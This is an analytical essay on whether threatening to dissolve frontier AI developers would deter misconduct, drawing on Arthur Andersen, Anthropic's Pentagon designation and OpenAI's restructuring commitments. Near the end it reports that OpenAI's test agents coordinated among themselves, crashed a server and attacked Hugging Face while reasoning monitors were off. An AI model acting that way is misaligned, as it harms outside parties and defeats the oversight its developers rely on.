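Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States and had 85,000 employees worldwide in 2001. By the end of 2002, about 3,000 were left. Federal prosecutors had charged it with a single crime, and most of its business disappeared within months, though no state had asked a court to dissolve it. If a frontier developer could fail that quickly, an attorney general might destroy it just by filing suit, before a judge looked at any evidence.

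### From the shredding to the Supreme Court

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that used a network of partnerships to hide its losses. Enron paid Andersen more than $50 million in 2000, according to Landsman's *Death of an Accountant* (2003). The dates below are mostly from Brickey's *From Enron to WorldCom and Beyond* (2003) and Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited*.

| Date | Event |
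|---|---|
| October 16–19, 2001 | Enron announces a $618 million quarterly loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, opens an inquiry, and Enron tells Andersen. |
| October 23 | Andersen's Enron team begins destroying documents on a large scale. Staff send almost two tons of paper to the main Houston office for shredding. |
| November 8 | The SEC serves a subpoena, and the shredding stops. |
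| December 2 | Enron files for bankruptcy. |
| March 2002 | A grand jury indicts Andersen for obstruction of justice on March 7. Prosecutors make the charge public on March 14. |
| April | David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, pleads guilty. |
| June 15 | A jury convicts Andersen after ten days of deliberation. |
| End of August | Andersen stops auditing public companies. |
| October | A judge fines the firm $500,000, the legal maximum, and puts it on probation for five years. |
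| May 2005 | The U.S. Supreme Court reverses the conviction. |

Andersen had chances to avoid the trial. Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors, says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* that the firm refused to plead guilty, then turned down a deferred prosecution agreement that required no guilty plea, and demanded that the Justice Department clear it of any wrongdoing. He says prosecutors suggested such an agreement again after the indictment, and Andersen again refused. Buell has an interest in blaming the firm. A Wall Street Journal headline from April 17, 2002, which Landsman cites, mentions "glitches" in a possible deal, so Andersen may have been more willing to settle than Buell suggests.

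### What ended the firm

Arthur Andersen began losing clients before its trial. Public companies must have an outside auditor check their accounts, and investors must be able to trust that auditor. Andersen's reputation was already poor. In 2001 it had paid $7 million to settle SEC charges that it issued misleading audit reports for Waste Management, and it faced claims of hundreds of millions of dollars over its audit of an Arizona foundation. As more clients left after the Enron scandal, Andersen asked for the earliest possible trial, and the judge scheduled it for 47 days after hearing the request.

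The conviction ended what was left of the business, because an SEC rule automatically bars anyone convicted of a felony from practising before the agency, which an auditor of public companies has to do. The $500,000 fine hardly mattered, since it was about 1% of what Enron had paid the firm in a single year.

Almost three years after the verdict, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that anyone at Andersen knew they were doing wrong. The Court did not find the firm innocent, but by then there was no business left to retry. A judge who dissolves a company can suspend the order while the company appeals, but no judge could have stopped Andersen's clients from leaving before the Supreme Court ruled.

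Ainslie puts the job losses in the United States at about 28,000, roughly the firm's whole American workforce. Many partners and auditors soon found work elsewhere, but administrative staff had a harder time. The lasting harm to employees was therefore smaller than the usual figure suggests.

### The argument over the lesson

Ainslie considers the prosecution misguided and argues that prosecutors should charge a business only when no civil penalty would be enough. She objects to the automatic SEC bar because it let prosecutors decide whether the firm survived. She also criticizes how little prosecutors had to prove. Under federal law, a crime by any one employee can make the firm guilty, even if the employee is junior and is disobeying firm policy. The Andersen jurors did not have to agree on which employee had the criminal intent.

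Buell draws nearly the opposite lesson. He agrees that a criminal charge can do enormous damage to a company's reputation and that nobody can control how much. But he argues that companies take prosecutors seriously because they fear this damage, and that prosecutors must be ready to charge a company that refuses a reasonable settlement. He thinks Andersen was unusually fragile because it sold trust, and notes that BP and Siemens both survived criminal cases.

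After Andersen collapsed, the Justice Department used deferred prosecution agreements much more often. In 2005, for example, it used one to spare KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, which admitted helping wealthy clients evade taxes and agreed to pay $456 million. A conviction might have left only three firms able to audit the largest companies.

Prosecutors who think a company is too important to convict have trouble punishing it when it breaks one of these agreements, as Boeing's case illustrates. Boeing signed one in 2021 after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2024 the Justice Department told a court that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal, the department switched to a deal that required no conviction, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

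Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested the fear behind this policy. He used law professor Brandon Garrett's database of convicted organizations to trace what happened to the publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. None failed because of its conviction. Markoff also found that many plea deals required compliance programs, which supporters of deferred prosecution had treated as one of its main advantages. He concluded that prosecutors should convict more companies and save deferred prosecution for extraordinary cases.

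The study has several weaknesses:

- **Selection.** Prosecutors may have offered deferred prosecution to the companies most likely to collapse. The convicted companies would then be the ones that prosecutors already expected to survive.
- **Choice of defendant.** Prosecutors can let a minor affiliate plead guilty to protect the main business, as they did in Purdue's first case.
- **Type of company.** Andersen was a partnership with no publicly traded shares, so a study of public companies leaves out the case that started the argument.
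- **Cause.** When a company fails after a fraud, someone has to judge whether the conviction or the fraud itself was responsible.

Even so, the study is good evidence against the claim that a conviction normally destroys a large company. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if prosecutors also convicted fragile companies.

*Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey, 2004) compared how often each auditor's clients had to correct their published accounts, using about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001. After adjusting for the clients' size, industry and region, it found no significant difference between Andersen and the other big firms. Corrections are an imperfect measure of audit quality because they miss errors that nobody discovered, but the result suggests that clients who left Andersen did not generally move to a better auditor. If every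 frontier developer takes similar risks, destroying one might likewise do little for safety.

Mary Kreiner Ramirez and Steven Ramirez defend the harsher approach in *The Case for the Corporate Death Penalty* (2017). They argue that the government had strong evidence of fraud at the biggest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but settled for fines that innocent shareholders paid when it should have broken up the banks and prosecuted the executives responsible. Their strongest point is that it is unfair to spare a company because it is large. A planned break-up would also give officials time to protect customers, time they did not have when Andersen's clients were leaving.

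The two sides disagree less about the facts than it seems. Most big companies survive a conviction, but a company may not if the conviction cancels a permission it needs or if its customers are paying for its honesty, and both conditions applied to Andersen.

### What a frontier developer cannot do without

The United States does not appear to require a licence to train or sell AI models, so a developer has no exact equivalent of Andersen's right to audit. The government can still restrict foreign sales. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models. A developer also depends on several groups that could abandon it.

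**Computing suppliers.** Access to computing is the closest match to Andersen's audit licence, because a developer that rents its computers cannot serve customers for a single day without them. Few companies can supply a frontier developer. Particle News reports that Anthropic has arranged gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and rents a large data center linked to Elon Musk. But Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose money if they cut it off, a reason to stay that Andersen's clients did not have. A chipmaker has less power than a cloud company because it can refuse new orders but cannot take back chips it has already sold.

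A developer that spends more than it earns must keep raising money, and a dissolution suit could scare investors away. That could put a weaker developer out of business well before trial, while one with large cash reserves could wait for the outcome.

Business customers mostly want a model that works, and many would keep using one from a developer with a criminal record. Trust matters more where customers give the model confidential files or let it act on their systems. If a developer had lied to them about break-ins by its own agents, customers in banking and health care might leave quickly, but having to test a replacement would slow departures.

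Researchers can leave together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the company reinstated him within days. But those employees were defending their leader, and an outsider's lawsuit might unite them in the same way.

**Government contracts** are probably the easiest to lose. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. That was less than 1% of the roughly $14 billion in annualized revenue that Particle News reports for February 2026. The greater danger is that the government could also order its other contractors to stop dealing with the developer.

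### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The government tried that in 2026. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop them as well, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

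Anthropic publicly refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have military contracts, so enforcing Hegseth's ban literally would have stopped them from selling computing power to Anthropic.

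The formal decision on March 3 was narrower. Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. He relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
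| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the orders and the designation | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The official explanation, a four-page memo, suggested that Anthropic might disable Claude during military operations. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On March 4, the day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

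Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, replies that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to ban contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

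In the Washington case, the majority held that the 2018 law covers what a supplier does, regardless of its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary contract terms could now count as a security threat. That would matter to any developer that limits how customers may use its models. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would agree to a rehearing. The decision lets the Pentagon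 keep Claude out of its contractors' defense work until the full court rules otherwise.

### How Anthropic's business held up

Federal agencies began cutting Anthropic off the same day. The Treasury, the State Department and others cancelled or blocked access. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic told the court that the measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon said in Fortune that by June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

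The company grew quickly anyway. Its annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a share offering, Particle News reports. Investors had just put in another $65 billion, at a valuation of about $965 billion. Two federal agencies, the National Security Agency and NASA, still started using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

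This is fairly strong evidence that a leading developer can lose most of its federal business without collapsing, but weaker evidence about the other kinds of pressure. Lin blocked the broad ban on dealing with Anthropic after 27 days, so we don't know what would have happened if the cloud companies had obeyed it. Demand for AI was also rising so fast that Anthropic could lose billions in sales and still grow. The company may yet lose more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers delaying purchases or demanding extra protection in their contracts.

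The accusation also differed from Andersen's. Nobody had convicted Anthropic of a crime, and its dispute with the Pentagon gave most customers no reason to doubt that Claude worked. Some may have admired its position. A developer convicted of hiding dangerous test results would face more of the distrust that ruined Andersen. It might still survive if its models were better than its competitors', whereas Andersen's clients could get much the same service from four other firms.

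Anthropic's experience also shows a danger in relying on commercial pressure to discipline developers. The government used that pressure against a company that was insisting on safety limits, before any court had heard the case. In a dissolution suit, the state would have to prove serious misconduct before the company lost its charter.

A sudden collapse would also leave nobody responsible for the models. Andersen's main assets were its people and client relationships, which could move to rival firms without endangering the public. A developer that lost its customers and investors would probably end up in bankruptcy, as Character.AI did, with its model weights for sale. If the developer is financially weak, an attorney general should therefore seek protection for the weights on the day of filing rather than wait for a dissolution order.

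## Whether the threat of dissolution changes a developer's conduct

If the threat of dissolution made all developers more careful, a state would not have to dissolve any of them. No state appears to have asked a court to dissolve a frontier developer, so there is no direct evidence that the threat has this effect. The question has to be judged indirectly, from a well-known theory of why severe penalties help regulators, simple arithmetic about what a threat is worth, and one negotiation in which Delaware and California obtained safety commitments from OpenAI.

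### Why a severe last resort might help

The theory comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which argues that regulators should begin with persuasion and get tougher only when a company will not cooperate. They draw the possible measures as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base, because regulators use it most often, and closing the business for good is the narrow top. The left column below follows their pyramid, and the right column gives a rough equivalent for an AI developer.

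| Step in the pyramid | Equivalent for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Meetings about test results and incidents |
| Warning letter | Written notice that the attorney general considers a practice unlawful |
| Civil penalty | A fine, such as up to $1 million per violation of California's transparency law |
| Criminal prosecution | A charge of fraud or computer crime |
| Temporary closure or suspension of a licence | An injunction against training or releasing a model |
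| Permanent loss of a licence | Dissolution |

In this theory, a company has a reason to agree early if it knows that continued refusal leads to the penalty at the top of the pyramid, so the regulator seldom has to impose it. If penalties do not rise, a company can gain by stalling, because it postpones the cost of complying and may get a better deal.

A threat can also help employees who already want to obey the law. While studying inspections, Braithwaite saw coal mine safety directors take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a safety improvement, and point out the files that proved it. The head of safety at an AI company might similarly use a state's threat to win an argument with colleagues who want to release a model sooner.

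The evidence that big threats work is weaker. In the 1980s Braithwaite and a colleague sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or revoking a broadcaster's licence, but rarely used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns". But the study could not measure whether the agencies achieved their goals. Companies may have obeyed because they feared these powers, or the regulators may have been too close to the industry to use them.

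On his website, Braithwaite lists newer studies in support of the theory, including a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on deterring corporate crime. They favored a mixture of measures over any single one. That is a good reason to have many steps in the pyramid, but it helps little in judging how much the top step adds.

Ayres and Braithwaite also warn against relying on one drastic penalty. A regulator whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air cannot use it for an ordinary offence, and the station knows this. They compare this to juries that refuse to convict rapists when the sentence is death. Braithwaite writes in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that a regulator with a big stick also needs, "crucially, a hierarchy of lesser sanctions".

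The current penalties for AI developers are small fines and dissolution. Injunctions or fines tied to revenue could fill the gap between them. A developer is more likely to take the threat of dissolution seriously if it has seen the state use those measures first.

The enforcement pyramid fits AI badly in two ways. It depends on repeated contact between regulator and company. The nursing home inspectors Braithwaite studied came back every year or two, but an attorney general may have no dealings with a developer until something goes wrong. The pyramid also gives offenders a second chance, which is unwise if the first serious failure could kill many people.

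### The limit on fines

In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), the law professor John Coffee explains why fines sometimes cannot deter a company. He starts from the economist's view that a company compares the gain from a crime with the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a crime would gain $1 million and the chance of being caught is 25%, the fine must be at least $4 million to deter it. If the chance is only 8%, the fine must be at least $12.5 million, which a company worth $10 million cannot pay. Raising the fine further would achieve nothing, since a company that cannot pay $500,000 has no more to fear from a fine of $5 million.

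Coffee calls this the "deterrence trap". It arises mostly with offences that are profitable and easy to hide. He thought safety violations were easier to hide than price-fixing, because price-fixing involves several companies, any of which can expose it. Skipping a safety test is the kind of offence he had in mind, since it can happen entirely inside one company and its eventual victims may never hear of it.

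The trap is less of a problem for the richest developers. Investors valued Anthropic at about $965 billion in 2026, so a legislature could multiply the maximum fine many thousands of times over before it exceeded what the company could pay. The low limits in current statutes are the more immediate obstacle to stronger deterrence, so a state could start by raising them.

The trap also applies to dissolution, because shareholders have limited liability and no penalty on the company can cost them more than their investment. Coffee (2022) still treats this as a limit on what punishing shareholders can achieve. He adds that the alternative, making executives answer for crimes committed by others, is contrary to American legal tradition. Dissolution can at most bring the penalty close to the limit. If an AI disaster caused damage worth several times the company's value, even certain dissolution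 would not make the owners take the full damage into account.

Dissolution can stop a company that ignores penalties, which a fine cannot do. Ayres and Braithwaite mention charter revocation as a way to deal with businesses too irrational to respond to deterrence. In a proposal on the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, law professor Mihailis Diamantis would abolish corporate fines because they have not changed behavior as much as people hoped. He wants courts to order companies to reform themselves instead. This approach has an advantage for AI because a better test environment, unlike a payment to the state, protects the public directly.

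### A simple model of the threat

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pay for a safety measure, such as a more secure environment for testing AI agents. If its owners think only about the risk of dissolution, the measure pays for itself when

c < d × q × (V − R)

The letters stand for the following:

- **c** is the cost of the measure, including profits lost through delay.
- **d** is the cut in the chance that the authorities catch the company in gross misconduct.
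- **q** is the chance that a court then dissolves the company.
- **V** is what the company is worth to its owners.
- **R** is what the owners recover in the winding up.

Dissolution costs the owners V − R. Multiplying this by q gives their expected loss once the company is caught, and multiplying that loss by d gives the part that the measure avoids. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | d | q | Loss to owners | Most the threat justifies spending |
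|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolution is unlikely | 0.10 | 0.02 | $100 billion | $200 million |
| Dissolution is a real prospect | 0.10 | 0.20 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Dissolution is unlikely and the assets sell well | 0.10 | 0.02 | $10 billion | $20 million |
| A certain $1 million fine | 0.10 | 1 | $1 million | $100,000 |

In the first case, a court dissolves only one in fifty of the companies caught, yet the threat justifies 2,000 times as much spending as the certain fine does. A certain fine would have to be $2 billion to justify the same spending. This is the best argument for keeping dissolution available even if courts almost never order it.

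The result depends entirely on q, which nobody can measure because there are no cases to count. It is the product of several uncertain probabilities. If an attorney general sued in one case out of five, won a dissolution order in one of five suits, and half the orders survived appeal, q would be 0.02. Deterrence depends on what managers believe, and managers who think no judge would ever close their company will treat q as zero. The threat then justifies no spending, however valuable the company is.

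The steps of the pyramid matter in this model because q depends on the developer's record. A developer with a clean record may face a q close to zero. For one that has already broken a court order, q might be 0.20, and the same safety measure would be worth ten times as much as at 0.02. This is another reason for an attorney general to seek a clear injunction first.

The measure might also lower q, because judges are more lenient toward a company that tried to prevent the harm. Suppose it cuts the chance of being caught from 0.30 to 0.20 and q from 0.02 to 0.01. With $100 billion at stake, the expected loss falls from $600 million to $200 million. The measure is then worth $400 million, twice what the simple formula gives.

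The threat is also weaker because a contested case takes years and owners care less about distant losses. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss of $100 billion five years from now counts as about $62 billion today. The formula also leaves out harm to the public. A $300 million measure that would save thousands of lives fails the test in the first case, so the threat alone would not persuade the owners to pay for it. Owners also gain from anything that makes the company harder to catch, so the threat can encourage them to hide misconduct as well as prevent it.

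### Why a court would hesitate

Dissolving a large developer would hurt people who had done nothing wrong, because customers would lose tools they rely on and employees would lose their jobs. Coffee observed in 1981 that severe penalties pass through a company and fall on the relatively blameless, and that judges may refuse to impose them for this reason. Attorneys general notice these costs too. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the state's terms for OpenAI's restructuring, opens by crediting the company with thousands of jobs, more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit to California, and additional tax revenue in the future.

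National security is another reason to hesitate over dissolution. Federal officials who see AI as a contest with China could tell the court that closing a leading American developer would help its Chinese competitors. A state judge would not have to accept this argument, but few would ignore it. But the federal government does not protect every developer. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to exclude Anthropic from military work.

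Elections affect an attorney general's decision to sue. OpenAI had more than 500 million users by May 2025, and an attorney general who tried to close the company would soon face voters who use its products. After a disaster, voters might instead demand dissolution. The threat is therefore likely to do most to deter misconduct that could cause a visible catastrophe and least to deter repeated small violations, even though those violations may be the best warning of a catastrophe.

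### What owners and managers stand to lose

Shareholders may recover much of a dissolved developer's value because they receive whatever is left after the receiver pays the creditors. If a court let the receiver sell the developer as a working business, as happened with Purdue's operations, the owners of a solvent company could recover most of its value even though the attorney general had won the case.

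On the other hand, an AI company can lose value quickly when its researchers leave, as Character.AI did. Restrictions on who may buy the models would lower R further, and an order to destroy the models would lower it most. The terms of the winding up therefore affect how much the threat deters, and an attorney general who wants a strong deterrent should announce early that the state would ask for strict terms.

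Many investors would lose less than V − R suggests. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic but also sell AI services of their own, and a pension fund may own shares in most of the industry. If one developer closed, its customers would move to competitors, and these investors would recover part of their loss there.

Managers make the decisions, and their interests can differ from the owners'. A founder with billions of dollars in shares would lose a great deal if the company were dissolved, but an executive whose bonus depends on this year's release might have left before a court ruled, and could expect a good job elsewhere in any case. Some managers also have money at risk outside the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 review by critics, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Dissolution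 would probably reduce the value of those investments, but a pause in OpenAI's growth might too.

In 1981, Coffee proposed pursuing the company and the responsible individuals together, because the same evidence often works against both and each has a reason to testify against the other. A realistic threat of a ten-year ban from the industry might influence a frontier developer's executive more than a remote threat to the company.

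### How competition raises the cost of care

A safety measure costs a developer more when its rivals do not take it. Suppose the secure test environment costs $20 million to build but delays a release by two months, and competitors win $300 million of the developer's business during the delay. The total cost, c, is then $320 million, more than the $200 million of spending that the threat justifies in the first case. If every developer had to build one, the developer would keep most of that business, and c would fall toward $20 million.

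OpenAI itself described this pressure in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California. The letter reports that Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI, and that Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion that year. It warns that better-funded companies without a charitable mission would overtake OpenAI if it could not raise money on similar terms. The spending was real, though OpenAI had reason to stress the danger because it was defending its restructuring.

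A threat to dissolve one developer does less to change conduct than the same threat against all of them. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid of escalating regulation for whole industries, in which the government begins with self-regulation and moves to stricter rules if the industry abuses its freedom. Most of the main developers have Delaware charters, so Delaware's attorney general could do something similar by publishing the kinds of misconduct that would lead to a suit against any of them.

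### Two requests for action against OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring is the closest thing to a test of these ideas. The company began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, with limits on investors' profits. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023 but soon reinstated him under pressure from employees and investors, and directors who had reportedly voted to remove him left the board.

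The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) wrote to California Attorney General Rob Bonta on January 9, 2024, that these events suggested the subsidiary now controlled its parent. It asked him to investigate and, if appropriate, seek the nonprofit's dissolution. The letter relied on sections 6510 and 6511 of California's Corporations Code, under which a nonprofit can be dissolved for failing to carry out its purposes. Because a nonprofit has no owners, its assets would have gone to other charities, and Public Citizen suggested giving them to new foundations for AI ethics and safety. It cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer whose conversion in the 1990s put more than $3.2 billion into charitable foundations.

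The request had a serious legal weakness because those sections appear to cover only nonprofits chartered in California. The nonprofit was registered in California but chartered in Delaware. Delaware could have brought such a case, but Public Citizen had not written to it.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which a new public benefit corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would fund work in health, education and science. More than fifty organizations objected in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated April 9. They asked Bonta to do three things:

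1. Investigate OpenAI, with a full accounting of its charitable assets.
2. Sue to stop the restructuring until the state had resolved the problems.
3. Transfer the assets, at a value of at least $97.4 billion, to charities independent of OpenAI.

The minimum value came from an offer that Musk and other investors had made for the assets. The petitioners did not ask for dissolution, although their third request would have left the nonprofit with almost nothing. They also warned that control by a public benefit corporation would be a poor substitute for control by a charity.

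OpenAI changed its plan on May 5, before Bonta had publicly acted on the petition. The nonprofit would keep control after all. Ten days later, the company's lawyers answered the petition with several arguments:

- **No conversion.** The nonprofit was not becoming a business or giving up control, so the petitioners wanted Bonta to block a plan that no longer existed.
- **No diversion of assets.** The nonprofit had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019, based on an independent valuation, and its remaining assets were still dedicated to charity.
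- **No improper private benefit.** The company needed to give employees a share in its success to attract the researchers its mission required.
- **Self-interested critics.** Musk and other competitors would profit if OpenAI failed.

The first argument was correct when the lawyers made it, but only because OpenAI had just dropped the plan challenged in the petition. In the letter, they avoided the questions of which state's law applied and how much authority Bonta had by saying that the company was cooperating with both attorneys general. The point about competitors is a fair warning about Musk, but it does not apply to foundations and unions, which had no competing products to sell.

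### What OpenAI promised

California signed its agreement on October 27, 2025, and Delaware announced its own decision not to object the next day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group. The two states obtained largely the same safety terms:

1. On safety and security issues, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".
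2. The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation's board. It oversees and reviews safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models. A contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.
3. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
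4. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and not on the Group's. The chair may attend all of the Group's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors receive, including anything extra about safety.
5. OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" from its AI.

The third term is the strongest because it lets people with no duty to investors stop a product. However, it most clearly covers releases, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during testing. The committee's approval right may also cover training and tests, but the contract that defines it is not public. The fifth term sets no standard that a court could easily enforce.

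Other terms support these five. The Foundation had a year to appoint a second director who does not also sit on the Group's board. OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet California officials every quarter. California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a change to the Group's mission. A San Francisco court hears disputes over the California agreement, which sets no penalty for a breach.

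*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan, compares the result with OpenAI's first proposal.

| Subject | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | No | On safety and security decisions |
| Foundation's control | None beyond its shares | Appoints all the Group's directors and has approval rights over safety |
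| Oversight by attorneys general | Almost none | Over the Foundation's use of its control, and over 20 commitments |
| Foundation's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | About $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Promise to stop competing with, and assist, a safer project close to AGI | Not mentioned | Kept as a principle, but not written into the Group's charter |

The attorneys general clearly changed the outcome. But before the restructuring, the mission came before profit in every decision, and the nonprofit had a right to all profits above the investors' limits, so the states limited a loss more than they won new protections. The Group's other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

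The OpenAI Foundation will get extra shares if OpenAI Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* warns that this gives the people responsible for safety a reason to prefer speed. The arrangement could also make dissolution less likely, because closing the Group would destroy much of the wealth of one of the world's largest charities, which the attorney general seeking dissolution has a duty to protect.

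### Which power produced the promises

The threat of dissolution probably had little to do with how Delaware and California oversaw OpenAI's recapitalization. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) dates the start of Attorney General Kathy Jennings's review to October 9, 2024, exactly nine months after Public Citizen's letter, and says she was responding to news of the planned conversion. In Delaware the attorney general represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's agreement relies on a statute for supervising charities and their assets and does not mention dissolution.

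In return, the states agreed not to object to the transaction OpenAI wanted, provided that the company had given them complete and accurate information. OpenAI had admitted in its May letter that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that the money it did raise was conditional on changing that structure soon. A lawsuit could therefore have hurt OpenAI within months, even if the states eventually lost.

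In the model's terms, q was high, and the loss was large and would have come soon. Blocking the transaction would also have been easy to defend politically, because ChatGPT would have kept running and nobody would have lost a job immediately. The threat of dissolution has none of these advantages.

The possibility of dissolution may still have influenced OpenAI. Its lawyers would have known that Delaware can revoke a charter for abuse, and Jennings said publicly that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". But she could have brought simpler cases, such as a suit against the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duties. Showing that the possibility of dissolution made a difference would require private records in which OpenAI's managers or directors discussed it, and none appear to be public.

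Attorneys general could not press other developers in the same way. Google and Meta have no charitable parent, and Anthropic did not need an attorney general's permission to sell shares to the public. Even with OpenAI, the attorneys general lost most of this bargaining power once the restructuring was complete. California can review certain future changes, at the Foundation's expense, but the agreement gives it no express veto.

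### A year of compliance

The public record shows that OpenAI has met many of the formal terms. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said the committee had also caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted. His testimony is the best evidence that the commitments affect conduct, but he was describing his own committee's work and did not publicly say which dangers led to the delays. The committee also existed before the agreement, so it might have requested the delays anyway.

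The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second separate director on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. But the choice of Christiano went beyond what the agreement required, because the new director did not have to know anything about safety.

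The harder question is whether safety really comes first in the company's decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), in a review from September, rates compliance with the mission-only term as doubtful because of the Hugging Face attack. Its account gives these dates:

- **May 12:** OpenAI's agents begin communicating with one another on an internal message board.
- **June 27:** Staff link suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advise that stopping the test "was not required".
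- **July 4:** The agents crash an internal server, and the company fixes it.
- **July 7:** The tests resume, before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. These facts are strong evidence of carelessness but weaker evidence of a broken promise, because the first term restricts what directors may consider, and nobody outside the company knows whether the directors or the committee heard about the warning signs. If they did not, the commitments failed in a different way, because the committee did not have the information it needed to intervene.

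The committee may also lack the means to find out. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". When the states announced the agreement, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported doubts about the Foundation's independence, and OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' questions about possible safeguards.

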